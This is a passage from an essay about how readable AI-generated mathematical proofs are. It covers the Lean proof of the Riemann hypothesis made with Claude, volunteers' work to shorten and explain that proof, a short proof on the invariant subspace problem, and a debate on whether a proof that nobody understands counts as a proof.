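But there was no paper for people to read. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had assumed that he couldn't produce anything readable, so he didn't try to keep the proof short and enjoyed the big number instead. "I bet most is unnecessary in the end," he added. Jay (2026)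 reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the files contained any comments.

McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's reaction: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett also describes a rival 940-page argument by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, which mathematicians could read. About 90 people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Masullo's argument didn't prove the theorem, unlike Alpöge's, which mathematicians couldn't read.

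### Shortening the proof

Volunteers began by deleting code that the final theorem did not use. Jay reports that this could remove only about 8 percent of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Dehaye (2026) reports in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that further work brought the reduction to about a fifth.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a complete rewrite. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, about 230 times fewer than the original. Another edition, meant for readers, has about 300,000 lines of code plus explanatory comments and a guide. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted the compact edition and that it proves the same theorems as the original.

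Most of the original length therefore had nothing to do with the depth of the mathematics. Volunteers who mapped the first version found that the final argument made up only 6.6 percent of it. The rest built tools, many of them well-known theory that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. If the 6.6 percent refers to lines, the final argument alone took more than a million lines, about 15 times the length of the whole compact edition, so it must also have been much longer than necessary.

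Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but that calculation uses the joke figure of 250,000 pages for the original. Using 60,000 pages instead gives about 310. Both estimates are crude because compact code fits more into each line. Still, specialists have coped with even the higher page count before.

The next reduction may be harder. By 27 November, contributors had made more than 2,000 further changes to the readable edition, but it was still about 480,000 lines long, including comments. Dehaye, who once worked on a related problem about the primes, thinks the effort is stuck and needs a larger idea. Two days without progress is little evidence of that. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini nearly proved, in 500 pages, that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages 25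 years later, in 1824.

### Explaining it

People also started writing explanations within a day, mostly with help from AI systems. Rubinstein had a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page one the next day, written with Claude and two other AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. A reader can learn how the parts of the argument fit together, but still has to trust the Lean code for the hardest ones.

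McBurnett lists several later efforts. Rubinstein wrote a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola, with Claude drafting, produced a 73-page account that identifies the steps it accepts without checking. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive guide linked to individual lines of code. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist.

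Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though the extension still depends on three published theorems. This goes further than explanation and looks like "using", one of the four grades of legibility. But if AI systems did most of the work, the extension shows that they can build on the proof, which doesn't mean that people understand it.

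### Known ideas in an unfamiliar combination

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on an easier version of the problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a root is repeated. For example, (x − 2)³ has the root 2 with multiplicity three. You can detect a repeated root by differentiating the polynomial, but you can't differentiate a whole number, so mathematicians had no obvious way to adapt the argument to whole numbers.

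Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which are an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X links, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this length to astonish other mathematicians. The surprise was in combining two known ingredients on such a scale.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how widely the proof draws on different parts of mathematics. He divided mathematics into 35 fields by clustering about 30,000 highly cited papers, then used Claude to assign the steps of five Lean proofs to those fields. The five were the Riemann proof, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and three proofs that people had found, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem. Zador found that the Riemann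 proof was the broadest. Its steps covered the equivalent of 12 evenly used fields, and 29 percent of the links between steps joined two different fields.

These figures are rough. Zador is not a mathematician, and the method sorted each file by its name and the names of the results in it, or, for two of the five proofs, by the file name alone. The Riemann proof also includes a lot of standard theory that Mathlib lacked, so some of its breadth may come from gaps in the library.

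Zador adds that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such a problem would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. If the map is even roughly right, the proof is closer to the second possibility. Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could.

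That comparison recalls the perfect chess moves whose only justification is a huge tree of variations. Nobody has found a short explanation for many of those moves, but the Riemann proof became 230 times shorter in five days. Whatever search method Claude used, the proof it found had much more structure than a table of winning moves.

### Two proofs that people could follow

The invariant subspace problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space in a regular way. Rotating a globe moves most points but leaves its axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace. As *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains, every linear operator on a finite-dimensional complex space keeps at least one line in place in this sense. The open question was about Hilbert spaces, where lengths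 and angles make sense even in infinitely many dimensions. Does every bounded operator there have a closed invariant subspace, apart from the zero point and the whole space? (A bounded operator can't stretch points by an unlimited factor, and a closed subspace contains all its limit points.)

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published Claude's proof that the answer is no. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace by coupling many small blocks. Two mathematicians had built similar operators in the 1980s, but only on Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. In 2023, two preprints had argued that the answer for Hilbert spaces was yes.

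The paper is five pages long, according to the headline of Antipov (2026), *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research"). *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the Lean version has 3,753 lines and that three independent checkers accepted it. The Lean version is about a twentieth as long as the compact Riemann proof. Within four days, the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a step-by-step explanation of the construction.

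In November, Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, reported that human experts had also gone through its proof and understood it. Roughly, the conjecture is that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. A startup called Physical Superintelligence proved it early that month with a system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model.

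These two cases are encouraging because they show that a system can far surpass people at discovery and still produce results people can understand. Generations of specialists failed to find the operator, yet one of them could explain it to others within days. The retinal network output only a score, so researchers had no argument to follow.

### Why a result can be hard to understand

Critics often call AI proofs incomprehensible, which can mean at least three different things: that a proof is too long, that it combines known ideas in unfamiliar ways, or that it uses concepts unconnected to anything people already know.

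A proof can be too long for people to follow even when every step is easy. Someone who read ten pages a day would need more than 16 years to read 60,000 pages. Human proofs can have the same problem. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, took many mathematicians well over 10,000 journal pages. The original Riemann proof is the clearest example of a result that was illegible mainly because of its length, and most of that length was avoidable. The invariant subspace paper shows that an AI proof can be short.

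Editing is less able to make a proof understandable when the difficulty comes from an unfamiliar combination of fields. Alpöge admits to having little mastery of one of the areas the Riemann proof depends on. Twelve specialists could each read the steps in their own field, but by Zador's count nearly a third of the links cross from one field to another. Twelve fields form 66 possible pairs, and few people know both fields in any given pair well. The proof is therefore slow to understand but not out of reach, since a team could work through these links together or a student could learn the relevant parts of each field.

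None of the three proofs has so far revealed a concept without an anchor. A Lean proof could hardly contain one in the strictest sense, because it has to define every term using earlier terms, back to Mathlib and a few axioms. Every object therefore has an exact description, though it may be far too long to be useful.

The argument may still lack a concept that would make it simple. Before mathematicians defined a group, they proved similar facts separately for rearrangements of objects, symmetries of shapes and remainders in division. The definition let them prove each fact once for all these cases. If Claude relied on a comparable idea without defining it, readers would see hundreds of separate steps and wrongly conclude that the proof was hard to understand only because it was long. McBurnett reports that Alpöge thinks the real lesson of the proof is that mathematicians still lack the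 right concepts.

The Lean and Mathlib communities likewise expect mathematicians to find "new ideas" in the proof, and they could be right even if it needs no new kind of mathematics. If somebody finds a definition that replaces most of the remaining 76,000 lines, that will be good evidence that a concept was missing, and it will show that people can learn it. It would be worrying if no such definition turned up and specialists still couldn't say why the argument works after years of trying. After two weeks, it is far too soon to tell which will happen.

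All three theorems also answer questions that people had already asked in their own terms. If a general system has concepts with no human anchor, they are more likely to appear in questions that nobody has thought to ask. Companies have little reason to announce answers to such questions, and mathematicians would have little reason to read them.

### Whether it is a proof if nobody understands it

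De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that checking by computer is not enough. Proofs have traditionally been something mathematicians can grasp and share, so anyone with the right training can see for themselves why a theorem is true. On this view, a derivation that is correct but unintelligible is not a proof in the full sense, because it gives people neither insight nor their own grounds for believing the result.

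De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. On the standard account, such a proof works because someone could in principle expand it into a complete formal proof. They think the large number of AI formalisations may lead mathematicians to reconsider whether the formal version is the ideal.

This argument shows a drawback of accepting results on the authority of a checker, but it does not cast doubt on the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis is true whatever we call the 17 million lines, and hundreds of results that assumed it are now proved. The drawback is that a mathematician who relies on the hypothesis today is in much the same position as a doctor who prescribes a drug that works for unknown reasons.

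The AI proofs also differ in whether they meet the standard. A specialist can read the invariant subspace paper and check it personally, so it seems to be a proof in the full sense. The Riemann derivation could become one as people explain it. If so, whether people can understand a result depends partly on what they do with it after a system produces it.

Tao wants mathematicians to get more credit for that work. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he calls for less emphasis on being the first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing proofs. He thinks the most valuable part is giving a theorem its "right proof rather than its first proof". He expects proofs to become abundant, but journals and prizes date from a time when proofs were scarce.

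The number of new papers supports his concern. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, counts 722 papers in OpenAI's October release alone. If each took one expert a month to digest, the batch would occupy about 60 experts for a year. The Riemann hypothesis attracted volunteers immediately because it was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and the retinal puzzle likewise attracted several research teams, but most of the 722 papers will not get that much attention.

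AI systems could help digest these proofs, as they already have for the Riemann proof. Tao calls their record at exposition "decidedly mixed", because they tend to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. That would be a serious fault in a teacher, though training might fix it more easily than it could fix a lack of shared concepts.

### What mathematics makes easier

Mathematics suits this kind of translation unusually well because its terms have exact definitions and a computer can check whether a simplified argument still works. Sernau's team could rewrite almost everything in the Riemann proof, and others could confirm within a day that the new version still proved the same theorems. Nobody could run such a check on a simplified account of an AI system's reasons for preferring one legal strategy or economic policy. The account might be clear and persuasive but leave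 out whatever made the original advice good.

Even in mathematics, automated checking needs supervision. The Xena post warns that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had systematically run them on much of OpenAI's release. About 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without any because of a sign error.

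A checker may also give people less reason to understand a result. Engineers who can't verify a design have to study how it works before they trust it, but mathematicians who only want to use the Riemann hypothesis can now do so without reading the proof. The people who still study the proof do so out of curiosity or for professional credit.

A readable proof also doesn't show which concepts the model used to find it. The invariant subspace paper describes an operator and shows why it has the required property, but it need not record what made Claude try coupled blocks, or how many other constructions Claude rejected and why. Anthropic's researchers also improved the presentation, so some of the paper's clarity is theirs. In the Riemann work, Alpöge steered Claude towards the setting in which it found the argument.

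Researchers could adapt Kim and colleagues' prediction test to find out whether people had learned Claude's way of thinking. They would give new problems to specialists who had studied the paper and ask which construction Claude would try first. A specialist might understand every line of the five-page paper and still predict no better than a colleague who had never read it. Researchers could also ask Claude for its reasons, but they would need to check its answers as they would any other model's account of itself.
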